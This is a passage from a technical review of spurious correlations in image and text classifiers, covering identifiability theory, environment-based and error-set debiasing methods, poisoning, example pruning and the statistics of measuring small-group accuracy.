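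- *X′<sub>v</sub>* differs from *X<sub>v</sub>* and contains at least one feature from *X<sub>s</sub>*.
- *X′<sub>v</sub>* and *X′<sub>s</sub>*, together with some random noise, generate exactly the same *P*(*X*, *Y*).

The proof uses the fact that one can write a joint probability as a product in any order. In particular,

$$P(x_v, x_s, y) = P(x_s)\; P(y \mid x_s)\; P(x_v \mid y, x_s)$$

Read from left to right, this is a recipe in which the spurious feature comes first:

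1. Draw the spurious feature from its own distribution.
2. Draw the label given that feature. To do this, Lin and colleagues take a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it with the inverse of the label's cumulative distribution. With two labels this is just a biased coin. In the example, the label matches the colour if the number is below 0.9.
3. Draw the original core feature given both the label and the spurious feature.

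If there are several core features, it is enough to exchange one of them and leave the rest in place.

More data would not help, because the theorem is about the distribution itself, not a limited sample from it. It also applies when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. For Waterbirds, the recipe would be to choose a background, assign the label "waterbird" with probability 85% for water and 1.6% for land, and then paste in a bird that matches the label. A person would reject this account because they know what "waterbird" means, but that knowledge is not in the data. Likewise, hair in CelebA is a bias only if the label is supposed to mean something other than hair colour.

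The theorem allows any process that fits the data, however contrived. Lin and colleagues therefore conclude that methods that succeed without environment labels must rely on an extra assumption, and that researchers should state it.

### One training distribution, two right answers

Lin and colleagues tested this with two sets of coloured digits. In CMNIST, a version of the Colored MNIST task, shape is the core feature and agrees with the label in 75% of the training images. Colour agrees in 80% of one environment and 90% of the other. In their new set, MCOLOR, colour is the core feature and agrees in 85% of both environments, while shape agrees in 80% of one and 70% of the other. When the environments are pooled, both sets have the same proportions of the four combinations. The spurious feature agrees with the label in 10% of the test images.

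One study compared empirical risk minimisation, Environment Inference and Learning from Failure with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which uses environment labels. IRM penalises a model if the best classifier built on its internal representations differs between environments.

| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, CMNIST (shape is core) | Test accuracy, MCOLOR (colour is core) |
|---|---|---|---|
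| ERM on the core feature only | not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment Inference | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

No method without environment labels did well on both tasks. ERM and Learning from Failure relied mostly on colour, and Environment Inference relied on shape. Each method's training accuracy was nearly the same on both tasks (for example, 86.4% and 86.3% for ERM), so each seems to have learned much the same rule on both.

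### Naming the feature or recording environments

The simplest way to decide between the interpretations is for a person to say which feature is spurious, but that person has to think of the feature first. Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, mention background, time of day and camera angle as features a developer might have to anticipate.

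Records of where the data came from can replace judgement about which feature is the shortcut. In CMNIST, how often colour agrees with the label changes between environments, while shape agrees with it 75% of the time in all of them. In MCOLOR, shape's agreement with the label changes and colour's stays the same. IRM can therefore use the environments to identify the core feature in each dataset.

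This works only if the environments differ in the right way. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) describes how a spurious feature comes to look invariant as two training environments become more alike. In a simulated example from *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two environments leave two candidate sets of invariant features, and only a third environment rules one out. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives conditions under which only one set of features qualifies as invariant. The relationship must vary between environments whenever a core feature is left out or a spurious one is added, and spurious features must be unable to compensate exactly for a missing core feature.

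Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure the diversity of environments with a number γ, which describes how far the average spurious feature moves between environments when the core feature stays the same. If γ is zero, it can be impossible to identify the core features even with unlimited data. In one of their models, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

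$$n^* \propto \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where |𝓔| is the number of environments and the number of features is fixed. Doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed from each, so the total stays the same. Doubling γ reduces the total to a quarter. A few very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than many similar ones, although every spurious feature has to vary. Hospitals that use different scanners but the same chest drains would not expose a shortcut based on drains.

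Even with suitable environments, finding the core feature may be computationally hard. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search would find the core feature from a moderate number of examples, but any fast algorithm would have to solve a problem that they assume to be intractable. This is a worst-case result that depends on that assumption.

The core feature, shape, will also look spurious if one hospital makes more labelling mistakes than another, because the relationship between shape and label will then differ between the hospitals.

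### Auxiliary information

Data often come with a date, a location or some other side information even when nobody has defined environments. Lin and colleagues' method, also called ZIN, uses such a variable *Z* to divide the data. It searches for the division ρ(*Z*) that makes a model's features look as unstable as possible, while training the model to use features that stay stable anyway. The method finds the core features if *Z* meets two conditions:

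$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every division } \rho$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for every spurious feature } X_s^k \text{ and some } \rho$$

*H* is conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains when one knows the quantities after the bar. The first condition requires that *Z* adds no information about the label once the core features are known. The second requires that, for each spurious feature, at least one division shows that the feature's relationship to the label varies.

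Suppose the 1,000 digits are dated, and colour agrees with the label in 85% of the earlier half and 95% of the later half, while shape agrees with it in 75% of each. Dividing the digits by date leaves the uncertainty about the label given shape at 0.811 bits, but reduces the uncertainty given colour from 0.469 to 0.448 bits. Only this reduction of 0.021 bits identifies colour as spurious. If colour agreed in 80% of the earlier half and 100% of the later half, the reduction would be 0.108 bits, five times as large.

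Lin and colleagues also prove that, under some further assumptions, both conditions are necessary. This rules out using the inputs and labels as *Z*. A method that can divide the images in any way can separate those whose colour agrees with the label from those whose colour doesn't, which makes colour look unstable. It can also divide them by whether shape agrees with the label, which makes shape look unstable. Environment Inference is such a method, because it gives every example its own probability of belonging to each environment.

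Lin and colleagues then simulated data in which the spurious correlation changed strength halfway through a period of time. ZIN received the time of each example, while IRM received the true division into two halves. The table gives the lowest accuracy across four test sets with different spurious correlations.

| Core feature agrees | Spurious feature agrees (first half, second half) | ERM | Environment Inference | ZIN | IRM |
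|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9%, 70% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 99.9%, 80% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| 90% | 99.9%, 90% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| 80% | 99.9%, 70% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| 80% | 99.9%, 80% | 15.1% | 56.4% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| 80% | 99.9%, 90% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 64.7% | 65.3% |

ZIN came within a point of IRM every time. Both lost about ten points as the two halves became more alike, though part of that loss may be because the shortcut was also stronger on average.

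In practice, it is hard to know whether *Z* meets the conditions. It must not be a direct cause or an effect of the label, and checking this requires knowledge of how the data arose. In one experiment, networks learned to classify land cover from satellite data and were then tested on a new continent. ZIN's accuracy was 66.1% with location as *Z* and 62.5% with climate variables, compared with 58.3% for ERM and 64.8% for Environment Inference. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference between ZIN's two results to the information that climate itself contains about land cover.

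Another experiment tested smile detection in CelebA, with gender as the spurious feature. ZIN had no gender labels but used seven other annotations, such as "young" and "eyeglasses". Its worst test accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 47.6% for ERM and 75.0% for IRM with gender labels. One of the seven annotations was "high cheekbones", which a smile might well affect, so it isn't clear that the first condition held.

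ZIN's guarantee also requires that a spurious feature still cause a penalty when the model uses other features alongside it. This condition fails if a core feature predicts the label perfectly, because then no uncertainty about the label is left to reduce. Lin and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, but Waterbirds is close to one.

### Assuming that the easier feature is spurious

The methods in the previous section need no extra data because they assume that a network learns the spurious feature first. The 1,000 digits show what happens when the core feature is easier to learn. Suppose an identification model learns colour. Its error set is the 100 images in which colour disagrees with the label. If each of these counts nine times, as in Just Train Twice with λ = 9, colour agrees with the label in only 900 of 1,800 cases and is useless for predicting it. Shape still agrees in 1,350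 cases (75%), so the final model will learn shape.

This is the desired result if shape is the core feature. But if colour is the core feature, the procedure has replaced a good model with one that relies on a shortcut, and accuracy falls from 90% to 10% on new images where shape agrees with the label 10% of the time. The calculation is identical in both cases, so the developer could not tell from the training run which one applies.

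The simulations by Lin and colleagues fit this account. Environment Inference scored lowest, at 16.8%, in the only setting where the core feature predicted the label clearly better on average than the spurious one did (90% against 85%). Its score rose as the spurious feature became more predictive, while ERM's fell.

Creager and colleagues suggest using validation data that contain the kind of change expected in use to choose the reference model for Environment Inference. A model that does much worse on those data than in training has probably learned a spurious feature. This check is sensible, but it requires data from outside the training distribution, and someone has to know which change to expect.

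### Mislabelled examples and outliers

Even if we know that the spurious feature is the easier one, the error set may not be clean, because an identification model also fails on mislabelled and damaged examples. Suppose 2% of the training labels in Waterbirds were wrong. About 70 landbirds on land would then be labelled "waterbird", alongside about 55 correctly labelled waterbirds on land. A network that relies on the background would get both kinds wrong.

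Outliers and minority examples need opposite treatment. Zeng and colleagues point out that methods for training with outliers often ignore the examples with the highest loss, while methods for minority groups give those examples more weight. One compromise, DORO, discards a share of the highest-loss examples and then concentrates on the remaining difficult ones. This works if outliers have higher losses than minority examples, but Zeng and colleagues note that the reverse can easily be true, and DORO then discards the minority examples. In their tests on Waterbirds, DORO's worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with contaminated data, compared with 52.5% for ERM, but 58.9% with clean data, compared with 60.8% for ERM.

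### Poisoned examples

An attacker may also insert misleading training examples, called poisoned examples, to teach a model some unwanted behaviour. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) added small numbers of them to Waterbirds and CelebA and ran Just Train Twice and GEORGE, the method that clusters a network's internal representations. These methods flagged 98% to 100% of the poisoned examples, 93% to 97% of the smallest minority group, and at most 12.5% of the majority groups.

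Giving the flagged examples more weight then helped the attacker. In one CelebA experiment, the attack succeeded in 97.7% of cases with Just Train Twice, but in only 0.3% when the researchers removed the poisoned examples from the error set by hand. Worst-group accuracy was about 79% both times, so checking it would not have revealed the attack. On Waterbirds, the same kind of attack succeeded in 20.4% of cases without this removal and 0.5% with it.

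The researchers also prove an impossibility result for identifying minority examples by their loss. In their setting, there are two labels, and the poisoned examples are ordinary examples with the wrong label. Because the model's probabilities for the two labels add up to one, a model that gives landbirds on land an average probability of 0.98 for the correct label gives mislabelled copies of them an average of 0.02 for the recorded label. A genuine minority group might average 0.2. The mislabelled examples are therefore harder to fit than any real group, provided that they come from the group the model fits best and are too few to change what it learns. If the probabilities within each group also vary little, almost every mislabelled example has a higher loss than almost every minority example.

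The proof does not depend on the attacker's intentions, so it also applies to accidental labelling mistakes. But the "impossibility" it shows is limited to methods that select every example above some loss, which will select the mislabelled examples too. If the mislabelled examples had the highest losses of all, a method could discard them and keep the examples with the next-highest losses, as DORO does.

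Defences against poisoning have the same problem, since they can discard minority examples along with the poison. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested EPIc, which discards training examples whose effect on the model is unlike that of others. It removed the smallest minority group at about the same rate as the poison. On a tenth of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% with standard EPIc and 54.8% when they prevented it from removing minority examples. Average accuracy was about 94% in both cases. They then combined EPIc with Just Train Twice, but getting the attack's success rate below 1% reduced worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points.

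### Clustering by gradients

Zeng and colleagues try to separate minority groups from outliers by asking how each example would change the model. Their method, GraSP, represents an example by its gradient, the direction and size of the change in the loss as each parameter changes. For logistic regression, a simple classifier that passes a weighted sum of the inputs *x* through a function σ to get a probability, the gradient is

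$$\big(\sigma(w^\top x + b) - y\big)\begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The first factor is the model's error, and the second is the input with an extra 1 for the constant *b*. Correctly classified examples have a small error, so they end up near zero. Misclassified ones stay roughly where they were, so a minority group should form a cluster, while damaged or mislabelled examples should be scattered. GraSP searches each class for dense clusters, treats them as groups and discards isolated examples. A second training run then focuses on the group with the highest loss.

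To test this, the researchers flipped 2% of the labels in Waterbirds and degraded another 3% of the images. They then scored how well each method's groups matched the true ones, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GraSP scored 0.745, GEORGE 0.260 and Environment Inference 0.008. GraSP's score was the same to four decimal places without the contamination, which is surprising if 5% of the examples really changed.

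Better groups did not always produce better models. On clean Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.5% with GraSP, 69.2% with Environment Inference and 75.2% with GEORGE. GraSP's and GEORGE's figures for contaminated Waterbirds are identical to their figures for CivilComments, probably because of a copying mistake, so the contaminated Waterbirds results are hard to use. On CivilComments, GraSP reached 68.0%, compared with 46.6% for ERM and 69.4% for a method given the true groups.

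GraSP depends on outliers being scattered and minority examples being close together. The results with EPIc cast doubt on this, because EPIc also detects isolated gradients and it removed most of the smallest minority group. Poisoned examples that resemble one another could also form a dense cluster, and GraSP would then give them extra weight. GraSP also doesn't resolve the ambiguity between shape and colour, because the 75 images in which only the shape agrees with the label resemble one another whether they are minority examples or systematic labelling mistakes.

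### Rare classes

Error sets on Waterbirds and CivilComments contained many examples simply because their label was rare. A rare class can also make a feature look predictive when it has no connection with the label at all. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a feature that is present in half of all examples regardless of class. The probability that it takes the same value in all *n* examples of the rare class is

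$$2^{1-n}$$

For ten examples, this probability is about 0.2%. But an image has many features, and among 1,000 independent ones of this kind, about two would match the rare class perfectly by chance.

Examples from the common class can correct this impression, because the feature also appears in half of them. They help less with a feature like a copyright tag, which may rarely appear outside the rare class. Adding common examples also makes the imbalance worse. In an experiment with tissue images, Hackstein and Bender used 100 examples of the rare class and made the hospital a misleading cue. Accuracy averaged over the groups rose as they added common examples, then fell when there were 30 common examples for each rare one.

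One remedy is to ask a teacher about edited images. A program changes an image just enough to make the classifier switch its answer, and the teacher, ideally an expert, gives the correct label for the edited image. If the teacher's answer doesn't change, the classifier has reacted to something irrelevant. The classifier then continues training on the original images and the edited ones, using the teacher's labels for the edited images.

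This raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 77.6% to 89.6% with 100 smiling or unsmiling faces in the rare class and ten times as many in the other. Focal loss, a common way to give difficult examples more weight, reached 83.3%. With 200 tissue images in the rare class and 30 times as many in the other, the score stayed at 91.5%.

According to the theorem, the data alone can't determine which changes matter. The teacher supplies that judgement. In these experiments, the teacher was a network trained on larger and better balanced data, so the method had information that focal loss didn't have. If that network had learned a shortcut, it would have approved the same shortcut in the classifier.

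## Data in which the shortcut feature is itself rare

Nearly all the methods described so far assume that the spurious feature is common. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026), for example, considers data in which most examples of each class share a spurious attribute value. The minority examples are the few that lack their class's usual value. But a rare feature can still predict the label if the few examples that contain it all belong to one class. Most of the data then lack the feature, so we can learn little about the shortcut from accuracy on them.

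### Eyeglasses in a gender classifier

Mulchandani and Kim built such a case from CelebA for the gender classifier described earlier. In the training set, some men wear glasses and no women do. The counts for the 50% version come from their appendix, and those for the 10% version assume the same total.

| Training images | 10% of men wear glasses | 50% of men wear glasses |
|---|---|---|
| men with glasses | 500 | 2,500 |
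| men without glasses | 4,500 | 2,500 |
| women without glasses | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| women with glasses | 0 | 0 |

A classifier that answered "man" for everyone with glasses and "woman" for everyone else would be right on 55% of the training images in the first version and 75% in the second. Glasses therefore predict the label poorly across the whole training set, but they always predict it correctly when they appear. By comparison, the background alone gives 95% accuracy on Waterbirds.

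The network did well on women with glasses when no man in the training set wore them, and significantly worse when 10% of the men did. Accuracy was also low when 50% of the men wore glasses. The paper shows the results as bars without printing the values, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

A neural network can learn a shortcut from just a few training examples. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a pattern to a few training images of one class, in data sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. With the strongest pattern, random noise spread across the image, the network learned to associate the pattern with the class from only one to three marked images. They counted a test image as affected if adding the pattern raised the probability of that class by more than ten percentage points, even if the predicted class stayed the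 same. Accuracy on unmarked test images barely changed, so an ordinary test set would not have exposed the problem.

They also tested natural features by removing every training photograph with a certain setting, such as autumn, and then putting back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, putting back ten such photographs, less than 0.02% of the training set, made the network significantly more likely to give that object's label to other things photographed in the same setting.

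### Why a first model does not separate the examples

Error-set methods need a first model that gets examples right when the spurious feature helps and wrong when it doesn't. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that favours simple rules, can encourage this. Mulchandani and Kim trained a network with a weight decay of 0.1, a thousand times their usual value, and compared its training accuracy on images with and without the spurious feature. In the CelebA hair-colour task, the two kinds of image were easy to tell apart by accuracy after two epochs. In the glasses task, they were not easy to tell apart after one or two epochs, even when half of the men wore glasses.

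A condition proved by Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, helps to explain this. Let β<sub>s</sub> and β<sub>c</sub> be the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. If

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

then early in training the expected loss is higher than that of a coin toss on minority examples and lower on majority examples. In Waterbirds, α is 0.95, so the background only has to be 1.1 times as strong as the bird. In the glasses data, if having no glasses counts as agreeing with "woman", α is 0.55 in the 10% version and 0.75 in the 50% version. Glasses would have to be ten times as strong as the face in the first case and twice as strong in the second. The theorem assumes that the feature agrees with the label in most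 of each class, which isn't true of the men here, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Even a perfect separation would not be enough for Just Train Twice. It could give more weight to men without glasses, which would make glasses rarer in the training set, but there are no women with glasses to give more weight to, so everyone with glasses would still be a man.

### Common features that are hard to learn

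These methods can also miss a spurious feature that is common but varied. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of SpuCoSun, a set of photographs of four kinds of place. An image generator added an object to each scene, and the type of object matched the kind of place in 98.5% of training images. In the simple version, each type consisted of one kind of object, such as golf balls for recreational places. In the varied version, each type included three kinds, such as golf balls, basketballs and tennis balls, and the network took longer to learn the spurious feature.

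| Worst-group accuracy | Simple objects | Varied objects |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| Environment Inference | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| equal sampling from the true groups | 64.4% | 69.9% |

With simple objects, the three methods that infer groups did about as well as sampling equally from the true groups. With varied objects, they did worse than equal sampling by 14.1, 7.7 and 4.0 points. ERM relied less on the varied objects, so the shortcut was weaker but harder to find.

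Joshi and colleagues checked the inferred groups and found that these methods assigned more minority examples to the majority when the objects varied. They explain that the network then uses core features to some extent even early in training, so its early behaviour is a less reliable sign of the spurious feature. The researchers also chose the methods' settings using a validation set with group labels, which an auditor without labels could not do. Poor settings could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70 points.

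Nearly every training image in SpuCoSun contains the object that matches its class, so the dataset does not test rare shortcut features. It does show that a feature's frequency alone doesn't determine whether a first model will reveal it.

### Which examples teach the shortcut

Mulchandani and Kim then asked whether every image with the spurious feature contributes equally to the shortcut. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and first measured how hard each training image was for a network that had trained for ten epochs. The score is

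$$\text{difficulty}(x) = \lVert p(x) - y \rVert_2$$

where *p*(*x*) lists the network's probabilities for the classes, and *y* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With two classes, this is √2 times the probability given to the wrong one. Because the images did not yet contain the artificial feature, the score mainly reflects how hard the core feature is to learn.

They then drew a vertical line through the middle of 100 images in one class, which is 2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set. One version used the 100 easiest images, and the other used the 100 hardest. At test time, they added the line to every image of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

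The model misclassified almost none of the test images in this way when the line was in the easiest images, even if the line was wide, but close to 100% of them when it was in the hardest images. The researchers repeated the experiment with groups of 100 images of increasing difficulty, and errors rose more than proportionally with difficulty.

The network learned the line at first in both versions. The errors were frequent in the first half of training and rare in the second when only easy images contained the line, but they stayed frequent or increased when only hard images contained it.

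The way cross-entropy weights examples may explain this. If the core feature already gives an easy image's correct label a probability of 0.99, also using the line barely reduces the loss. A hard image whose correct label has a probability of 0.2 has about 80 times as much effect on training, and the line may be the simplest way to reduce its loss. As with error sets, some of the hardest images may also be mislabelled. The line is especially useful for these images because the core feature points to a class other than the given label.

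The same experiment on sentence pairs gave a similar but less clear-cut result. Mulchandani and Kim removed all MultiNLI training pairs with negation words, then added "never" to the end of 100 contradictions, out of 191,504 training pairs. In the test set, they added "never" to pairs with the other two labels. Worst-group accuracy was 1.04% when the 100 contradictions were the hardest ones, 55.22% when they were the easiest, and 67.42% when no training pair contained the word. The easiest examples therefore lowered accuracy by 12 points, although Mulchandani and Kim conclude that easy examples do not contribute to the shortcut.

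### Pruning the hardest examples

If hard examples teach the shortcut, removing them should weaken it. Mulchandani and Kim first tested this on the glasses data, knowing who wore glasses. Removing the hardest 10% of the men with glasses significantly improved accuracy on women with glasses, while removing the easiest 97% brought no improvement. If 2,500 men wore glasses, as the appendix indicates, the 75 hardest images were enough to sustain the shortcut. But the paper also describes the hardest 10% as 1% of the training set, which would mean only about 1,000 men wore glasses.

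A developer who doesn't know about the glasses can't select only these men. The pruning method therefore works on whole classes:

1. Train a network for a few epochs and compute the difficulty of every training example.
2. Remove the same share of the hardest examples from each class.
3. Train a new network on the rest.

This relies on an even spread of examples with the spurious feature across all levels of difficulty. If half of the 5,000 men wear glasses, removing the hardest 500 men removes about 250 with glasses, the hardest tenth of that group. The researchers found this even spread in the glasses data. They also found it in CIFAR-10 when the line was only slightly stronger than the core feature, although the network still made the spurious error in 13.76% of cases. When the line was much stronger, the spurious error rate was 58.0%, and nearly all the images with the line were in the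 easier half.

Pruning a small share of the hardest images improved accuracy on women with glasses. It also helped on Hard ImageNet, where the training set had 100 photographs of skis and 59 of dog sleds with as little snow and other shared scenery as possible. When Mulchandani and Kim removed between 4% and 20% of each class, the network labelled fewer dog sleds as skis. Removing 4% meant removing only four photographs of skis. The results are again in charts without printed values, and with classes this small, chance could account for some of the difference.

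In standard benchmarks, the spurious feature makes even difficult examples easy to fit, so the hardest examples are mostly those without it. Pruning them would remove the minority groups. Mulchandani and Kim therefore use a different rule for these benchmarks and prune only the hardest examples that contain the feature, which requires group labels.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average |
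|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 74.8% | 98.1% | 65.9% | 82.8% |
| Just Train Twice | no | 86.7% | 93.3% | 72.6% | 78.6% |
| group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | yes | 86.0% | 93.2% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| pruning | yes | 90.9% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 81.1% |

Mulchandani and Kim's lead on Waterbirds is within the variation between runs (the nearest competitor in their comparison reached 90.3%), and group DRO did better on MultiNLI. They nevertheless call these results state of the art. They also made the two Waterbirds classes equally large, which may account for part of the gain there. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 92.5%, so errors on data like the training data became about four times as common. A 2025 press release from NC State, the researchers' university, nonetheless says that pruning has no significant adverse effects.

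### When pruning makes the shortcut worse

Someone who doesn't know the spurious feature can't check how it is distributed across difficulty levels, so they can't tell which pruning rule applies. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* shows what can happen if they choose the wrong one. It used the same difficulty score to select 40% of the training data in ten benchmarks. The table gives worst-group accuracy for five of them.

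| Data set | Random 40% | Easiest 40% | Hardest 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| coloured digits | 62.0% | 0.0% | 87.2% |
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 30.2% | 74.6% |
| UrbanCars, background only | 44.8% | 15.6% | 52.0% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| CelebA hair colour | 58.9% | 79.0% | 38.3% |

Pruning the hardest 60% of examples reduced worst-group accuracy on four of the five datasets, all except CelebA. Fazla and Hashemi found a similar pattern on Waterbirds when they kept only 10% of the images. Worst-group accuracy was 39.9% when they kept the easiest images, 62.2% with a random selection and 88.1% with the hardest. Lighter pruning might do less damage, and removing a small share of the data was enough on the glasses task.

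*The Impact of Coreset Selection* also gives some support to the idea that hard examples are harmful. In its experiments with equal numbers of examples from every group in Waterbirds and one version of UrbanCars, choosing the hardest examples within each group gave equal or lower worst-group accuracy than choosing at random.

Fazla and Hashemi accept the finding about core features that are hard to learn and try to avoid the problem by using two difficulty scores. They train one network to rely on the spurious feature and a second to learn what the first missed, then use each network's losses to score the difficulty of one of the features. Without group labels, training on the 10% of Waterbirds images selected this way gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for training on all images with balanced classes. But the method requires the first network to learn the spurious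 feature before the core feature, and this doesn't happen with the glasses. Neither this study nor *The Impact of Coreset Selection* repeated the glasses experiment or tested a similarly rare feature.

### Testing the other class with the feature

When the shortcut feature is rare, the informative examples are those that have the feature but belong to the class it is not associated with. In the score model from earlier, let *y* be +1 for men and −1 for women, and let *a* be 1 with glasses and 0 without. A model with weight 2 on glasses is right on 84.1% of people without them, the same as a model that ignores glasses. If 5% of people in the test data wear glasses, all of them men, its average accuracy is 84.9%, only 0.8 points higher than that of the model that ignores glasses. Its accuracy on women with glasses is 15.9%.

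Mulchandani and Kim excluded CelebA's photographs of women with glasses only from training, so they could still test on them. If a data set contains no such photographs, the tester has to collect some or add glasses to existing photographs of women, and then compare the network's accuracy on women with and without glasses. If there are more than two classes, the tester can also count how often the network's errors are predictions of the class correlated with the shortcut feature.

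The tester still has to suspect glasses first, and probably won't get the idea from a first model's errors. If the data have annotations for other attributes, the tester can list candidates by counting which attributes occur almost entirely in one class. Pruning doesn't require a candidate, but checking whether it helped does, because in this case the check is to measure accuracy on women with glasses.

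## How many minority examples a measurement needs

Suppose a tester collects ten photographs of women with glasses, and a gender classifier gets nine of them right. The observed accuracy is 90%, but another ten photographs might have given 70% or 100%. With so few examples, sampling error can be larger than the drop in accuracy the tester is looking for.

### Exact intervals for a group's accuracy

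If a model's true accuracy on a group is *p*, and the tester draws *n* independent examples from the group, the number of correct answers *X* follows a binomial distribution. After observing *k* correct answers, the tester can calculate an exact 95% interval for *p*. It runs from *p*<sub>L</sub> to *p*<sub>U</sub>, where

$$P(X \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

A true accuracy below the lower limit *p*<sub>L</sub> would produce a result at least this good less than 2.5% of the time, and one above the upper limit *p*<sub>U</sub> would produce a result at least this bad less than 2.5% of the time. If all *n* answers are correct, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit is 0.025<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

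| Correct answers | Observed accuracy | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 16% to 100% |
| 8 of 8 | 100% | 63% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55% to 99.7% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 466 of 642 | 72.6% | 69% to 76% |

The last row gives the result for the Waterbirds network trained by Liu and colleagues, tested on 642 images of waterbirds on land. Even with that many images, the interval is seven points wide.

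A perfect score on a small group is weak evidence of high accuracy. To show that accuracy is above 95%, using a one-sided test with the usual 5% limit, a tester needs at least 59 examples, even if the model answers all of them correctly. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would answer all 59 correctly with probability 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or 4.8%. With 58 examples, the probability is 5.1%, which is over the limit.

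These calculations assume independent examples. If a hospital contributes several X-rays of each patient, images of the same patient resemble one another, and the true uncertainty is larger than calculated. The interval also describes only one trained network. Training again from a different random start can change the group's accuracy by several points, and more test images don't reduce that variation.

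### Detecting a drop from 95% to 75%

Suppose a model is right on 95% of a majority group large enough to make this figure practically certain, and the tester wants to detect a true accuracy of 75% on the minority group. A simple rule is to report a drop if the number of errors on the minority group is so high that a model with 95% accuracy would reach it at most 5% of the time.

| Minority examples | Errors needed to report a drop | Chance of detecting the drop |
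|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6% |
| 8 | 3 | 32% |
| 10 | 3 | 47% |
| 16 | 3 | 80% |
| 17 | 4 | 65% |
| 21 | 4 | 81% |

Sixteen examples give the 80% chance of detection that researchers usually aim for. With 17, the chance falls because a model with 95% accuracy would make three errors too often, so the rule requires four. With 21 or more examples, the chance stays above 80%.

The tester needs more examples if the comparison group is also small. If the two groups are the same size, the usual approximation gives about 40 examples in each. Smaller drops also take many more examples to detect. To distinguish 90% from a known 95%, the tester needs about 150 minority examples.

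If the minority group makes up 1% of the data, a random sample has to contain about 1,600 examples to include 16 from that group, and about 15,000 to include 150. Searching for minority examples deliberately or making them by editing usually takes less work.

### Why the lowest accuracy is biased downwards

Worst-group accuracy has a further problem, since it is the minimum of several uncertain figures. Take four groups of ten examples, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% on each. Each group's observed accuracy is right on average, but the minimum picks out whichever group had the worst luck. Its expected value is

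$$\mathbb{E}[\text{WGA}] = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} P(X \ge k)^4 = 80.0\%, \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(10,\, 0.9)$$

The true worst-group accuracy is 90%, so the estimate is ten points too low on average. In a quarter of such tests, the estimate is 70% or less. With 100 examples per group it averages about 87%, and with 1,000 about 89%. More groups increase the bias. With sixteen independent groups of ten examples each, the lowest measured accuracy averages 71%.

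The bias is small when one group is much worse than the rest, because that group nearly always has the lowest measured accuracy. An uneven model can therefore look better than an even one. Suppose one model has a true accuracy of 80% on all four groups, and another has 75% on one group and 99% on the others. With ten examples per group, the measured worst-group accuracy averages 67% for the first model and 75% for the second, although the first model's true worst-group accuracy is higher.

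Splitting the test data removes this error. The tester uses one half to find the group with the lowest accuracy and the other half to measure that group's accuracy. The estimate from the second half is unbiased for the chosen group, but with few examples the tester may choose the wrong group.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

Statisticians who estimate figures for small regions from national surveys have a similar problem, and some of their methods also apply to AI systems. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) combines two ways of improving estimates made from a few labelled examples.

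The first is to use a second model's predictions. Suppose a tester has 1,000 unlabelled photographs from a minority group and can pay an expert to label 20. The second model labels all 1,000, and the tester calculates the classifier's accuracy against those labels. The tester then uses the 20 expert labels to estimate how far off this accuracy is on average, and corrects for the difference. If the second model is good, the result is more precise than one based on the 20 expert labels alone. The correction removes the effect of systematic errors in the second model's labels, but it is imprecise when based on very few expert labels.

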